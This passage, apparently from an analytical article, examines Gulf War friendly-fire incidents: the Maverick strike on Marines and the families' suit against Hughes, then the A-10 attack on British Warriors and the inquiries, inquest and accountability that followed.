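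The tests also suggest that failures were more common than the Air Force's 90% success rate implied. Of 65 D-model missiles fired in the same programme, 46 hit, or 71%, so a malfunction on any given shot is plausible. But that figure includes every kind of miss, so it does not show how often a Maverick left its target and flew towards something else. In the 1998 case, the pilot locked the missile onto a ground fire on a peacetime test range, so another pilot could plausibly have locked onto a flare in the middle of a battle.

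### The families' suit against Hughes

On 4 May 1992, relatives of six of the dead Marines sued Hughes Aircraft, which made the missile, and a related company, GM Hughes Electronics. They claimed that a manufacturing defect had made the Maverick stray from its intended target. The federal district court for the Central District of California dismissed the case that December and published its reasons the following September in *Bentzlin v. Hughes Aircraft Co.* (1993).

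In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), a case about a military helicopter crash, the US Supreme Court had protected contractors from state-law claims over designs that the government had approved. The families therefore alleged a manufacturing defect, meaning that the company had failed to build the missile to its design. They hoped that the protection would not cover such a claim.

Judge Letts held that nobody could sue over a manufacturing defect in a sophisticated weapon with no civilian counterpart, because proving that the defect caused the deaths would mean disclosing how the weapon worked. He also held that the law barred claims arising from combat, whatever the equipment. He reasoned that the fear of lawsuits could make manufacturers too cautious when troops needed weapons quickly, and that a soldier's family should not receive compensation that depended on which kind of wartime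 mistake had killed him. He rejected the families' argument that a company owes American troops properly made weapons, even if it owes the enemy nothing.

The judge gave two further grounds for dismissing the suit. The Secretary of the Air Force, Donald Rice, and the Acting Secretary of Defense, Donald Atwood, had invoked the state secrets privilege, which allows the government to withhold military secrets from a trial. It covered the missile's capabilities, A-10 tactics and the rules under which the pilots fired. The judge agreed that neither side could argue its case without that information. He also ruled that the suit would require a court to second-guess military decisions that the Constitution leaves to the President. The dismissal was "with prejudice", so the families could not bring the same claim again.

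The court therefore never tested whether the missile was defective. Judge Letts wrote that the families did not have "one scintilla of evidence" that Hughes had caused the deaths. That was a hard standard for them to meet, because they were asking for permission to gather evidence and he was upholding the privilege that kept it from them. He also did not find that the missile had worked properly. He noted that Hughes might have defended itself by blaming the pilot, the Marines' position or the missile's design, and he thought it plausible that the government had knowingly accepted a flaw.

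According to the opinion, the government had left the scene undisturbed and recovered part of the missile, and photographs showed the part's serial number. Sam Matthews, who had managed special projects in Hughes's Maverick office, said in an affidavit for the families that the number could lead to the missile's manufacturing history. The judge replied that the history would not be enough, because proving a defect would also require the secret design.

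The families also could not find out whether Iraqi countermeasures or electromagnetic interference had affected the missile. They wanted Hughes to say, but the court held that even a yes or no would reveal something about the missile's weaknesses. The Iraqis had probably jammed Marine radios earlier that evening, but that is not evidence that they interfered with an infrared seeker.

A criminal case against a different company also left the question open. In May 1994 Lucas Aul, which made electronic units for missile launchers, pleaded guilty to falsifying test results. It agreed to pay $4 million in fines and $7.5 million in restitution for the faulty parts, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Marine Widow's Retreat to Disillusionment* (1994). Carol Bentzlin, the widow of Corporal Stephen Bentzlin, suspected that one of these units had contributed to her husband's death. The company said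 none was on the aircraft, and the prosecutors had not investigated what caused the strike.

Bentzlin had reason to distrust official explanations. Soon after the battle, military authorities had told her in a letter that enemy fire had killed her husband and that no investigation was warranted. Officials later admitted the letter was a mistake.

### How strong is the malfunction finding?

The Marine investigators were in a much better position to judge than anyone working from the published accounts, because they had an undisturbed scene and a piece of the missile and could question the people involved. Their finding deserves more weight than the Pentagon's hurried statement in February or Time's story about the exhaust. It is reasonable to call malfunction the official and best-informed explanation.

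The investigators concluded only that a malfunction was "most likely," and the public evidence does not justify a firmer conclusion. No published account of a malfunction explains well why the missile hit the one vehicle beside the flare. A mistaken lock would explain it more easily, but there is no published evidence that the pilot put the cross hairs on Red Two, and the investigators presumably considered the possibility. In 1994 Colonel Fred Peck, a Marine spokesman, told the Los Angeles Times that the circumstances had been "investigated exhaustively" but that the exact cause might never be known.

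The most useful record would be a recording of the pilot's screen, if the aircraft made one. It would show what was under the cross hairs at launch, which could be enough to establish whether the pilot locked onto the wrong vehicle or the missile strayed. Records of the aircraft's altitude, heading and position at launch would replace the assumptions in the geometry. A radio recording would show whether the controller's correction reached the pilot who fired, and whether it came in time.

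The full investigation report should explain where the 6,000-metre figure came from and why the investigators favoured malfunction over a mistaken lock as the explanation. Tests on the recovered part and the missile's manufacturing history might identify a fault, though a clean history would not rule one out.

The division history's notes on GulfLINK cite two published accounts from witnesses on the ground, Pollard's article in the *Marine Corps Gazette* and Marty Kufus's "Eyewitness to Friendly Fire", both from 1992. Such accounts can help establish where the flare landed and which aircraft fired, but they cannot show what the pilot had locked onto, because nobody on the ground could see his screen.

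## How did two A-10s come to attack British vehicles far from their assigned target?

Both missiles that hit the British on 26 February apparently worked, and each destroyed a vehicle that a pilot had chosen. The pilots were over a company of British infantry, about 27 kilometres from the target the British had given them, but they believed they were looking at Iraqi tanks close to that target.

The fullest official account is a written answer that Archie Hamilton, the British armed forces minister, gave Parliament on 24 July 1991 (Hansard, 1991). He was summarising the findings of a British board of inquiry, whose report the government did not publish. Malcolm Rifkind, the Defence Secretary, told the Commons the following year that the pilots' statements answering the board's points had reached Britain only on 10 July (Hansard, 1992). The details about flying heights and the use of binoculars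 therefore probably come from the pilots' own accounts, but some soldiers on the ground said the aircraft were far lower.

### The halted company

C Company of the 3rd Battalion, Royal Regiment of Fusiliers, had fought through several Iraqi positions that day. By about 3 p.m. a short, intense sandstorm had passed, the sky was clear and visibility was good. The company was reorganising, with about 37 Warriors and engineer vehicles. The desert around it was flat, and its only features were a few Iraqi positions and some abandoned vehicles and equipment.

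Royal Engineers were about to blow up Iraqi guns nearby. The men of 8 Platoon had been out of their vehicles for about fifteen minutes when the company commander ordered everyone to get back in, close the hatches and move away from the guns. As they started to do so, a Warrior, callsign 22, exploded. Another Warrior, callsign 23, immediately moved in front of it. Some of the crew had just begun taking the casualties to the first aid post when callsign 23 exploded as well. Soldiers saw A-10s in the area but at first suspected mines. An earlier ministerial answer, given in April (Hansard, 1991), put the attack at shortly after 3 p.m.

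Earlier in the day, the headquarters of the 1st (British) Armoured Division had sent two flights of US aircraft, one after the other, to attack Iraqi armour at grid reference PT6857. The board found no evidence that either flight had attacked the wrong target. Two A-10s then reported to the British officer who gave them their task, the assistant divisional air liaison officer (assistant DALO). He meant them to attack the same place and said he gave them the grid reference, but the pilots denied receiving it.

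The pilots had a description of the target area from the pilot of a departing F-16 from the previous flight, and they found a place that seemed to match. Shortly afterwards they saw what they took to be about fifty Iraqi T-54 or T-55 tanks and support vehicles heading north. The lead pilot made two passes, at 15,000 and 8,000 feet, to examine the vehicles through binoculars, and saw no friendly markings. Each A-10 then fired one infrared Maverick from about 9,000 feet. The pilots reported the attack to the assistant DALO and left.

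Fifty vehicles sounded nothing like the target others had described, so the assistant DALO asked the pilots where they had attacked. Their leader gave the grid reference PT418518, and the assistant DALO realised at once that the Fusiliers were there.

The pilots' description doesn't quite match the company either. Counting 37 vehicles as fifty is an understandable mistake from the air, especially with abandoned vehicles nearby. "Heading north" is harder to explain, because 8 Platoon had been parked for at least fifteen minutes. The pilots may have inferred movement from the direction the vehicles faced, or seen other vehicles moving.

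### The distance on the map

The two grid references show how far apart the places were. The letters PT identify a map square 100 kilometres on each side. The first half of the digits gives the distance east of the square's western edge, and the second half gives the distance north of its southern edge. Four digits identify a one-kilometre square, and six identify a 100-metre square.

| | Grid reference | Kilometres east | Kilometres north |
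|---|---|---|---|
| Intended target | PT6857 | 68 to 69 | 57 to 58 |
| Reported strike | PT418518 | 41.8 to 41.9 | 51.8 to 51.9 |

Measured between the centres of the two squares, the strike was 26.65 kilometres west and 5.65 kilometres south of the target, or about 27.2 kilometres away in a straight line. Since the target could have been anywhere in its square, the actual distance was between 26.6 and 27.9 kilometres. This agrees with Hamilton's statement that the target was "over 20 km to the east" of the company.

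Nearly all of the error is in the first two digits, so someone who expects 68 and hears 41 can tell without a map that something is wrong. An A-10 flying at 320 knots covers the distance in less than three minutes, so the pilots could have reached the wrong area after only a short time flying in the wrong direction.

A verbal description is a poor substitute for a grid reference in flat desert. A four-digit grid reference picks out one of the about 2,300 one-kilometre squares within 27 kilometres of the target. The F-16 pilot may have described the right place accurately, but the desert was dotted with Iraqi positions and wrecked equipment, so many other places could have fitted the description. One of them may have been the area around C Company, which had Iraqi guns beside it.

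### What a read-back would have caught

If the assistant DALO had insisted that the pilots repeat the target's grid reference, he would have learned before the attack whether they had it, whichever side was right about the radio conversation. The pilots could not have repeated a reference that he never sent or that they didn't hear.

But a pilot can repeat "PT6857" correctly and still be over the wrong piece of desert. To catch that mistake, the pilots had to report the vehicles' position before firing so that somebody could compare it with the target's. The flight leader could have done this, since he gave a six-figure reference when the assistant DALO asked for one afterwards. His answer exposed the error immediately, and asking him a few minutes earlier would probably have prevented the attack.

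The board recommended that every mission brief include a grid reference, or a latitude and longitude, and that pilots always acknowledge it. This confirms that the pilot has received the target's position, but not that the aircraft has reached it. An Apache helicopter attack on 17 February shows why both matter. GAO found that the battalion commander leading the Apaches had read the wrong coordinate on his navigation system, so he placed two vehicles north of the friendly line, where ground troops had reported seeing the enemy. Coordinates did not save the crews of the vehicles, a US Bradley and an M113 armoured personnel carrier, because the commander applied the wrong ones to what he saw.

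It is still unclear why the A-10 pilots had no grid reference. John Hughes, the MP for the parents of one of the dead soldiers, raised one possibility in a debate that December, recorded in Hansard (1991). The *Independent* had reported that either the controller did not use a secret code word for verifying messages or the pilots did not know it. The code word was meant to stop the Iraqis from sending false instructions. Its absence might explain how the assistant DALO could have sent a reference that the pilots did not accept, but the pilots denied receiving the reference at all. The debate ended before Hamilton had answered the question.

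Even if the reference was lost on the radio, the pilots knew they didn't have one and could have asked for it. According to Time, an inquest jury later criticised them for failing to verify map coordinates before firing.

### A correct assurance applied to the wrong place

Before the attack, the pilots believed there were no friendly forces within 10 kilometres of their target. This was true of the Fusiliers, who were 27 kilometres from the actual target. But the pilots measured the 10 kilometres from the place they had mistaken for it. The British vehicles were within that distance, so the assurance seemed to rule out their being friendly.

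The vehicles were less than 10 kilometres from where the pilots thought the target was and about 27 kilometres from the real target. The pilots must therefore have been wrong about the target's location by at least 17 kilometres before they decided what the vehicles were.

The Los Angeles Times' *Controller Cleared Tragic Strike* reported an early account from US military sources, who told the BBC that a British controller had cleared the A-10 into the area and said that no friendly forces were within two miles. That is a smaller safety distance than in Hamilton's account, which is more reliable because the early one has the wrong date and only one Warrior. The difference has little bearing on the cause, since the Fusiliers were well outside both distances from the real target.

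The division's air planning procedures also allowed for more than 15 kilometres between any air target and friendly troops, and the board found that the planners had followed them. This distance protects troops from bombs that miss and from small navigation errors, but it could not protect the Fusiliers from pilots who were 27 kilometres away from the target.

The pilots and the ground forces each relied on the other to have the aircraft's position right. Neither had checked it, and nobody seems to have noticed the gap between their assumptions. Lieutenant General Charles Horner, who commanded the coalition air campaign, told Air & Space Forces Magazine that the American investigation had found this mutual reliance: the A-10 crews thought they had reached the correct area, and the troops below assumed that the crews had their own position right.

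The attack required both a location error and a misidentification. If the pilots had recognised the vehicles as British, they would presumably have held their fire and perhaps realised that they were lost. They could not have mistaken Warriors for Iraqi tanks at PT6857, because there were no Warriors there. The location error also made the misidentification much more likely, because it gave the pilots good reason to think that any armour they found was Iraqi.

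### What the leader could see

The two observation passes were a real attempt to check the vehicles. How much the pilots could have seen depends partly on how large a Warrior looks from the air.

A Warrior is about 6.3 metres long and 3 metres wide. From 15,000 feet (4,572 metres), it looks about as long as a 0.8-millimetre mark at arm's length, taken here as 60 centimetres. At that distance, the vehicle's length spans an angle of roughly 6.3 ÷ 4,572, or 0.0014 radians.

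That is for a pilot looking straight down, which is difficult from a cockpit. If the pilot looks 30 degrees below the horizon, the vehicle is twice as far away and looks half as long, even side-on.

| Height | What happened there | Warrior's length at arm's length, seen straight down | Same, seen 30° below the horizon |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15,000 ft | A-10 leader's higher pass | 0.8 mm | 0.4 mm |
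| 14,000 ft | Reconnaissance crew could identify vehicle types | 0.9 mm | 0.4 mm |
| 9,000 ft | A-10s fired | 1.4 mm | 0.7 mm |
| 8,000 ft | A-10 leader's lower pass | 1.6 mm | 0.8 mm |
| 6,000 ft | Reconnaissance crew could see panels | 2.1 mm | 1.0 mm |

A pilot would have had little chance of telling one armoured vehicle from another at these sizes with the naked eye, but the leader had binoculars. Hamilton did not state their magnification. If they magnified seven times, a Warrior seen from directly overhead at 15,000 feet would have looked about as long as the full moon is wide, and twice that from 8,000 feet. That is probably large enough to make out a hull and a turret if the pilot can hold the binoculars steady.

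A Warrior and a T-55 look similar from above. Both have tracks and a turret, and the T-55's hull, about 6.4 metres long and 3.3 metres wide, is almost the same size as the Warrior's. The clearest difference is the gun. A T-55's thick barrel extends more than two metres beyond the front of the hull when it points forward, while a Warrior's cannon is much thinner. A pilot had to look for this difference and see it clearly while flying. The British joint commander, who forwarded the board's findings, pointed out that the angle of view, weather and light can critically affect how much detail a pilot sees.

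The size calculation suggests that the leader had a fair chance of recognising the vehicles on the lower pass, but could plausibly have failed to.

### Panels and inverted Vs

The vehicles of 8 Platoon were correctly marked with fluorescent panels and inverted V symbols. These markings were a substitute for electronic identification. According to Hansard, Hamilton later told Parliament that no secure and effective electronic system for identifying ground forces existed during the war.

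The board noted that open hatches or equipment could have partly covered some of the panels. The platoon had been out of its vehicles for about fifteen minutes, probably with hatches open, and the leader must have made his passes shortly before the first missile hit. The order to close the hatches came only just before the explosion. If hatches were covering panels, they may have done so for most of the time the leader was looking.

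The inverted V was probably even less useful than the panels. The day after the Warrior attack, British Challenger tanks fired on two British Spartan vehicles from more than about 1,500 metres away. Hamilton said that the tank crews, using thermal sights, could not have identified the inverted V in those conditions. An aircraft at 8,000 feet is at least 2,400 metres from anything on the ground, so a pilot looking through the Maverick's infrared seeker had little chance of seeing one. A pilot might have had a better chance with binoculars, but the board didn't establish whether the pilots should have seen even the panels from the heights they flew at.

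The way the pilots used the markings was also a problem. An orange panel is strong evidence that a vehicle is friendly, but failing to see one is only weak evidence that it is hostile, unless the pilot could expect to see a panel if it was there. If pilots at that height missed the panels on friendly vehicles seven times out of ten, for example, failing to see any would multiply the odds that the vehicles were hostile by only 1 ÷ 0.7, or about 1.4.

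The Office of Technology Assessment similarly noted the limits of electronic systems that send a vehicle a query and wait for a reply. Such systems can sort vehicles into friends and unknowns, but identifying the enemies among the unknowns requires other information. For that, the pilots on 26 February relied mainly on their mistaken belief about where they were.

### The reconnaissance flight

After the attack, the assistant DALO sent a US Air Force reconnaissance flight over the area. The crew reported that they could identify the types of vehicle from 14,000 feet and see the fluorescent panels from 6,000.

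The reconnaissance crew identified the vehicles from 14,000 feet, which counts against the A-10 pilots. A Warrior looks only about 7% longer from that height than from 15,000 feet, the height of the A-10 leader's first pass. On his second pass, at 8,000 feet, it would have looked 75% longer than it did to the reconnaissance crew, if both were looking down at the same angle. Distance alone therefore cannot explain why he failed to recognise it.

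The reconnaissance crew saw the panels from 6,000 feet, lower than either A-10 flew according to the official account. A panel looks a third longer from 6,000 feet than from 8,000 and covers nearly 80% more of the view. The report therefore doesn't establish either that the leader should have seen the panels or that they were invisible from 8,000 feet.

The comparison is also less fair than it looks, because the reconnaissance crew flew after the assistant DALO had recognised the grid reference as the Fusiliers' position. Hamilton did not describe the crew's instructions, but the crew was sent to find out what was there and very likely knew that the vehicles might be British. They had a precise location to examine and no attack to prepare. Hamilton gave no details of their equipment, which may have been better than the A-10 leader's binoculars. By then, the soldiers may also have uncovered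 the panels by closing hatches or moving equipment.

So the flight is good evidence that an aircrew could recognise Warriors from that height that afternoon, but weaker evidence that a crew expecting Iraqi tanks would have done so.

### Why the pilots saw Iraqi tanks

The Office of Technology Assessment pointed out in its 1993 study that people often see what they are looking for instead of what is in front of them. Psychological tests show that people tend to recognise an object by guessing what it is and then looking for more evidence that the guess is right, whereas a scientist is supposed to look for evidence that it is wrong.

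The study's example comes from the hunt for the German battleship *Bismarck* in May 1941. British Swordfish aircraft from the carrier *Ark Royal* launched torpedoes at the British cruiser *Sheffield*, which looked nothing like the *Bismarck* and escaped only through skilful manoeuvring. The crews were looking for the *Bismarck* and assumed the first large ship they found was it.

The A-10 pilots had reason to expect Iraqi armour because they had been sent to attack it, thought they were near it, and had been assured that no friendly troops were close. Their experience of the war may have strengthened that expectation. Many Iraqi front-line units had stayed in fixed positions for nearly six weeks, until the ground offensive began, which made them easy to find and not difficult to tell from friendly forces, according to GAO. But by 26 February, coalition vehicles were driving through the same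 desert.

Invented numbers show how strong this effect can be. Suppose a pilot trusts the assurance and, before looking at a column, puts the chance that it is British at one in 1,000. He then sees something ten times more likely if the vehicles are British than if they are Iraqi. The odds are still about 100 to 1 that they are Iraqi. If he had been unsure of his position and started with even odds, the same sight would have made it 10 to 1 that they were British. Concluding that the vehicles are Iraqi is reasonable if the assurance applies to the place he is looking at. On 26 February it didn't, and the pilots couldn't reliably discover that by looking harder at the vehicles.

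This explanation fits the facts, but the published account is not enough to prove it. The board could not establish why the pilots misidentified the Warriors. Bad light, an awkward angle, poor knowledge of British vehicles or carelessness could each have contributed.

Some of the bereaved families suspected that the pilots had recognised their mistake during the attack. In the December debate, Hughes asked why two aircraft that had found fifty enemy tanks would fire one missile each and leave. The official account does not explain this. But the pilots reported the attack to the assistant DALO as a strike on Iraqi vehicles and gave him the correct location when he asked. They would probably not have done so if they already knew that they had hit the British, because it would have exposed them within minutes.

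Enough time passed between the two missiles for callsign 23 to move and for its crew to start helping the wounded. The second shot therefore required another choice of target, which could in principle have been a chance to catch the mistake. But Hamilton mentioned observation passes only by the lead aircraft. If the wingman relied on the leader's identification, two pilots selected targets but only one had examined them closely, and both had the same mistaken idea of where they were.

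Crews sometimes recognise friendly vehicles even when they expect to see the enemy. The Office of Technology Assessment described a group of American tanks that destroyed two Iraqi T-55s crossing in front of it. Minutes later, two more armoured vehicles appeared, moving in the same direction. Everything the crews knew suggested that these belonged with the T-55s, and the radio had confirmed that all other friendly vehicles in the area were behind them. But one gunner saw on his thermal sight the hot wheels typical of American infantry fighting vehicles, and he called out to hold fire. The vehicles belonged to American scouts who had strayed ahead of their unit.

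## What did the inquiries into the Warrior strike establish, and was anyone held responsible?

Nobody went on trial for the Warrior strike. A British military board cleared the Fusiliers and the officer who had tasked the aircraft, but it did not decide whether the American pilots were at fault. An inquest jury in Oxford later found that the pilots had killed the nine soldiers unlawfully. But an inquest cannot punish anyone, and English courts had no jurisdiction over American airmen for a killing in Iraq. The British government left any discipline to the US forces.

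### The British board

According to Hansard, Archie Hamilton, the armed forces minister, told the Commons in December 1991 that military investigators had started gathering information soon after the attack, but it had become clear that only a formal board of inquiry could establish exactly what had happened. Air Chief Marshal Sir Patrick Hine, the joint commander of British forces in the war, convened the board on 15 May, eleven weeks after the attack. The board was joint-service but followed Royal Air Force procedure.

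Hamilton defended the decision to keep the board's report secret. He said the main purpose of such a board is to find the facts and recommend ways to prevent another accident, and he stressed that witnesses had to give their evidence fully and frankly. The debate ended before he could finish the argument.

The board's firmest finding was that the Fusiliers bore no blame. They were operating as ordered and had marked their vehicles correctly, although the board noted that open hatches or equipment could have partly covered some marking panels. The board also found that the corps and divisional staff who passed tasks to the A-10s had followed established procedures.

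The board's decision to clear the assistant DALO is harder to explain. It found that he was not to blame "on the evidence presented", but the account of its findings in Hansard leaves the dispute over the grid reference unresolved. The board possibly cleared him because the procedures did not clearly require him to obtain an acknowledgement. It recommended making that a standing instruction, which suggests that it had not always been one.

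The board "did not establish" whether the pilots were at fault. This did not clear them, although some of the families thought it did. The pilots said they had relied on information from the previous flight and on their own positive identification of the vehicles as Iraqi. The board could not explain how they had misidentified the vehicles after two observation passes.

The board also could not easily find out, because it had no authority over American airmen and British officials apparently never questioned them in person. When an MP asked what discussions the Ministry of Defence had held with the pilots, the Defence Secretary, Malcolm Rifkind, replied that its contacts had been with the US government, which had sent statements and affidavits (Hansard, 1992). The pilots' written answers to the board's points arrived on 10 July, two weeks before Hamilton published the findings, which left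 little time for follow-up questions.

### The American investigation

It is unclear whether the United States held a full investigation of its own. In July 1991, the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Urged to Atone for 'Friendly Fire'* reported that the Pentagon had deferred to the British and had not conducted one. Five months later, however, Lieutenant General Charles Horner told Air & Space Forces Magazine what "the US investigation" had established.

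Both could be roughly right if the Americans collected statements without convening a formal inquiry. In May 1992 the US Department of Defense gave the inquest a 25-page document with statements from the pilots and others involved, according to Stars and Stripes.

In that document, the pilots said spotter planes had told them the vehicles were Iraqi tanks. In Hamilton's account, a departing F-16 pilot described the target area, but the A-10 pilots identified the vehicles themselves. If another crew had already called the vehicles Iraqi, that crew would share responsibility for the misidentification. But "spotter planes" may just mean the F-16, in which case the A-10 pilots may have thought its pilot's description of the target area identified vehicles they found somewhere else.

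The two versions also differ about the British liaison officer. The pilots said he had given them only a broad visual description of the target, which resembled the group of British vehicles. Hamilton mentioned no such description from the assistant DALO. The families' lawyers called the discrepancies "staggering".

The American document indicated that other US aircraft had flown over British troops that clear afternoon without mistaking their vehicles for Iraqi ones. This suggests that the pilots could have avoided the mistake, but the evidence is limited because the document's published summary doesn't give the altitude of those aircraft or indicate whether their crews already knew the British were there.

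The Deseret News, an American newspaper, said in an editorial after the inquest that a burning Iraqi tank had served as a reference point, that there was apparently more than one such tank, and that the pilots had fired without the required clearance. The editorial gave no source. If its account is correct, it would help explain how a description of the target area led the pilots to the wrong place.

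Horner was certain that no jury would convict anyone over the attack, which he blamed on wrong assumptions on both sides about where the aircraft were. His explanation is a good answer to any suggestion that the pilots meant to kill British soldiers, but a weaker one to a charge of recklessness, which would depend on whether they should have fired without confirming their position.

### The Oxford inquest

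English law requires an inquest when a body is returned to Britain. Its purpose is to determine the cause of death, and it cannot impose criminal or civil charges. The coroner, Nicholas Gardiner, sat with a jury in Oxford in May 1992. Stars and Stripes reported that, besides unlawful killing, the jury could have chosen accidental death or an open verdict, which would have meant that the cause was unclear.

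Sir Russell Johnston, the MP for two of the dead soldiers' families, told the Commons that the coroner, Gardiner, had directed the jury to return a verdict of unlawful killing only if it thought the pilots' action was "not simply careless but reckless". Broadly, recklessness means going ahead despite a serious and obvious risk, so an honest mistake about the vehicles would not have been enough.

The pilots sent a written statement but refused to testify. Raymond Seitz, the US ambassador, told the mothers of two of the soldiers that bringing the pilots to Britain would serve no useful purpose and could turn the hearing into a media circus. He also asked the families to consider the pilots' own grief. Prime Minister John Major gave another reason in Parliament, recorded in the John Major Archive's *PMQT* (1992). He said the US authorities had promised the pilots anonymity, and the pilots had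 provided information on that basis.

The Americans had a reasonable case for their position. Paddy Ashdown, the Liberal Democrat leader, asked Major to confirm that Britain would not let its own soldiers face an inquest or trial for tragic errors in war as if they had made them in peacetime. Major replied that it would depend on the circumstances, and added that the Americans had handled friendly fire against their own forces in the same way.

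But the refusal meant nobody could test the pilots' account. Gardiner told the inquest that their statement might be wholly true, partly true or untrue, but was beyond doubt not the whole truth. The families had wanted the pilots to answer the questions it left.

On 18 May the jury returned a verdict of unlawful killing for all nine men. Stars and Stripes reported that the jury said the pilots had made "clear errors" and failed to follow recognised procedures. Time summarised the finding as "reckless indifference to the rules of combat". Mark Stephens, a lawyer for the families, thought the jury had judged the pilots reckless because they flew around the desert without having or checking target coordinates.

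The pilots' main defence in the dispute with the assistant DALO was that they never received the grid reference, which may have hurt them here. If they had received it and flown to the wrong place, the error could have been an ordinary failure of navigation. Their denial implied that they had attacked without a grid reference, and they must have known at the time that they didn't have one.

The leader's two observation passes and the assurance about friendly forces were also evidence against recklessness. A pilot who didn't care whom he hit would probably not have looked twice. The verdict is therefore easier to defend as a judgement on the failure to confirm the target's position than on the misidentification.

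### Why the board and the jury reached different conclusions

The verdict did not strictly contradict the board's findings, although Martin O'Neill, Labour's defence spokesman, said it seemed to. The board had tried and failed to explain why the pilots attacked the wrong vehicles, but it had never found them blameless. The jury could decide that the pilots should not have fired when they did without explaining the mistake.

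The board also had reasons for caution that the jury did not. A board that exists to prevent accidents needs witnesses who will admit mistakes, so it has reason to avoid assigning blame on incomplete evidence. This board also depended on an ally for the pilots' statements, a relationship the jury did not have to protect. The jury had to choose a verdict at the end of a public hearing, and an open verdict would have been odd when everyone agreed that two American missiles had killed the men.

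The evidence was similar but not identical. The jury heard it at a public hearing that the pilots had refused to attend, and the coroner told the jurors that the pilots' statement was incomplete. This may have made the jurors less willing to give the pilots the benefit of the doubt. But the pilots' absence is poor evidence of guilt, because their government had backed their refusal and had its own reasons for keeping them away.

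The most important disagreement may have been over the rules in force that day. If pilots were already required to have a grid reference and acknowledge it, these two had broken the rules and the jury's criticism was well founded; otherwise, whoever wrote the rules was partly at fault. The board's recommendation suggests there was a gap in the rules. But Lord Williams of Elvel told the House of Lords that other A-10 pilots in the same area had carefully followed the procedures that day, and asked why these two apparently had not. According to Hansard (1992), Viscount Cranborne, the defence minister in the Lords, talked about new procedures and didn't answer him.

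### The families' objections

Several families rejected the board's conclusions as soon as they saw them. Terry Satchell, the father of one of the dead, called the inquiry "basically an appeasement for the Americans" and wanted an independent one. John Hughes, the MP for the parents of Fusilier Lee Thompson, set out the most detailed objections in the December 1991 debate. He spoke for 25 of the 30 minutes, leaving Hamilton five to reply.

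The table combines the main objections from that debate with those that MPs and peers raised after the inquest.

| Objection or question | Ministers' reply in these debates | What remained unanswered |
|---|---|---|
| The board began eleven weeks after the attack | An earlier military investigation had shown that a board was needed | Why it took so long to show this |
| The families received papers with large sections blanked out | The ministry had always intended to give as full an account as possible | What the missing sections contained |
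| The pilots fired only two missiles at what they thought were fifty vehicles | None | Why they stopped and left |
| Soldiers said the aircraft were as low as 150 feet | None, beyond the official account of an attack from about 9,000 feet | How low the aircraft flew |
| The controller may not have used a secret code word, or the pilots may not have known it | None | Whether this affected the grid reference |
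| Had the Americans disciplined the pilots? | That was a matter for the American forces | Whether they had |

Ministers left some of these points unanswered because time was short in the December debate. Hughes had asked whether the vehicles carried "black boxes" that friendly aircraft could recognise, and six months later Hamilton confirmed in Hansard (1992) that the two Warriors had no electronic identification equipment. But he and his colleagues had other opportunities to address the missiles, the aircraft's height and the code word, and their answers after the inquest did not cover these subjects.

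Hughes argued that the delay had let memories fade. He also accused the government of holding back its statement until 24 July so that the Commons could not debate it before the summer recess. Rifkind said that the pilots' statements arrived on 10 July and that the ministry wrote to the families on 23 July, which suggests a more innocent explanation. But this accounts for only the last two weeks of the delay, and the US authorities could presumably have questioned their own pilots during the previous four and a half months.

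The ministry's treatment of the families made suspicion more likely. Its letter in July gave the wrong date for the soldiers' deaths, and an official had to apologise. Hughes said the American report the relatives received was illegible. Margaret Ewing, another family's MP, asked Rifkind whether the statements of 10 July were the papers with substantial sections blanked out. He spoke generally about providing any relevant new information and did not address the deletions.

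The reports of low-flying aircraft were potentially the most serious. Fusilier Howard Finnan told the *Independent* that several fellow soldiers had seen the American aircraft approach at very low level. According to Hughes, aircraft specialists quoted by the newspaper supported his account. Lee Thompson's mother said the army had reprimanded Finnan for speaking to the press.

If the soldiers were right about the height, the pilots' account was wrong on a central point. From 300 metres away, a Warrior looks about eight times as long as it does from directly above at 8,000 feet. A pilot who passed that close at 150 feet would have had a much better chance of seeing the orange panels and the shape of the gun. But people on the ground can easily misjudge an aircraft's height, and other American aircraft flew over British troops that afternoon. The soldiers may also have seen the two A-10s after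 the attack instead of before it. Flight recordings, if any existed, could have settled the matter.

The small number of missiles fired is weak evidence that the pilots had recognised their mistake, because they could have been short of fuel or weapons, or been ordered elsewhere. In November 1991 Carl Ford, a US assistant secretary of defence, wrote to the British ambassador that the pilots left after the attack and reported to the controller. Hughes quoted the letter because it made their departure sound routine without explaining why they left.

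After the verdict, MPs tried again to get the pilots questioned. *Gulf War 'Friendly Fire' Incident* (Vaz, 1992), a Commons motion signed by 34 MPs, called for a full inquiry and asked the Foreign Secretary to request the pilots' attendance in Britain. Major said that all the available information had already been provided. He told MPs that Rifkind had passed a letter from the families to the US Defense Secretary, Dick Cheney, before the verdict (Hansard, 1992). Rifkind later discussed the verdict with Cheney "briefly" on the margins of a meeting in Brussels and had no plans to raise it again (Hansard, 1992).

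### What accountability followed

The US authorities knew who had fired the missiles. Because the two pilots had chosen the targets themselves, they could describe what they had seen and been told, and why they thought the vehicles were Iraqi. Much of what the public knows about the attack, including the two passes and the assurance about friendly forces, probably comes from their statements. The jury also had specific decisions by the pilots to judge.

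But the pilots remained anonymous outside the American system, and the inquest did not identify them. Major said in June 1992 that he did not know their names and did not believe he needed to, according to Hansard (1992). Neil Kinnock, the Labour leader, had told him that the families were not asking for the names, only for the truth about what had happened.

A British prosecution was never likely. Barbara Mills, the Director of Public Prosecutions, asked for the inquest papers the day after the verdict, but pointed out that English courts generally cannot try foreigners for offences committed abroad. Rifkind told the Commons that this applied to both murder and manslaughter. Ivan Lawrence, a Conservative MP, said that only the United States and Iraq had jurisdiction. Time reported soon afterwards that the British government had indicated it would not press charges.

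The United States expressed sympathy but did not offer the families money. President George Bush met relatives of British soldiers killed in the war, including the nine killed in the Warrior strike, at the White House. One of those present called his expression of regret "more than adequate", according to the Los Angeles Times' *Bush Offers Condolences to Kin of Britons Killed in Gulf*. Tom Lantos, a California congressman, had introduced a bill to pay each of the nine families $100,000 plus a death benefit of $5,000 or $6,000, the same as the families of Americans killed in action received.

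In September 1994 the families still had no offer of compensation from the United States. General Sir Peter de la Billière, who had led the British troops in the Gulf, criticised this in an interview reported in the Los Angeles Times' *British Gulf War Commander Calls for Compensation*. He contrasted it with the American response that April, after US fighters shot down two US helicopters over northern Iraq and killed 26 people. The Defense Department awarded $100,000 each to the families of two British officers who died, and the Air Force charged one of its fighter pilots with negligent homicide. The later case shows that the United States could choose to pay allied families and bring charges over a mistaken attack, although the pilots' conduct is not directly comparable because patrolling a no-fly zone is different from supporting a ground offensive.

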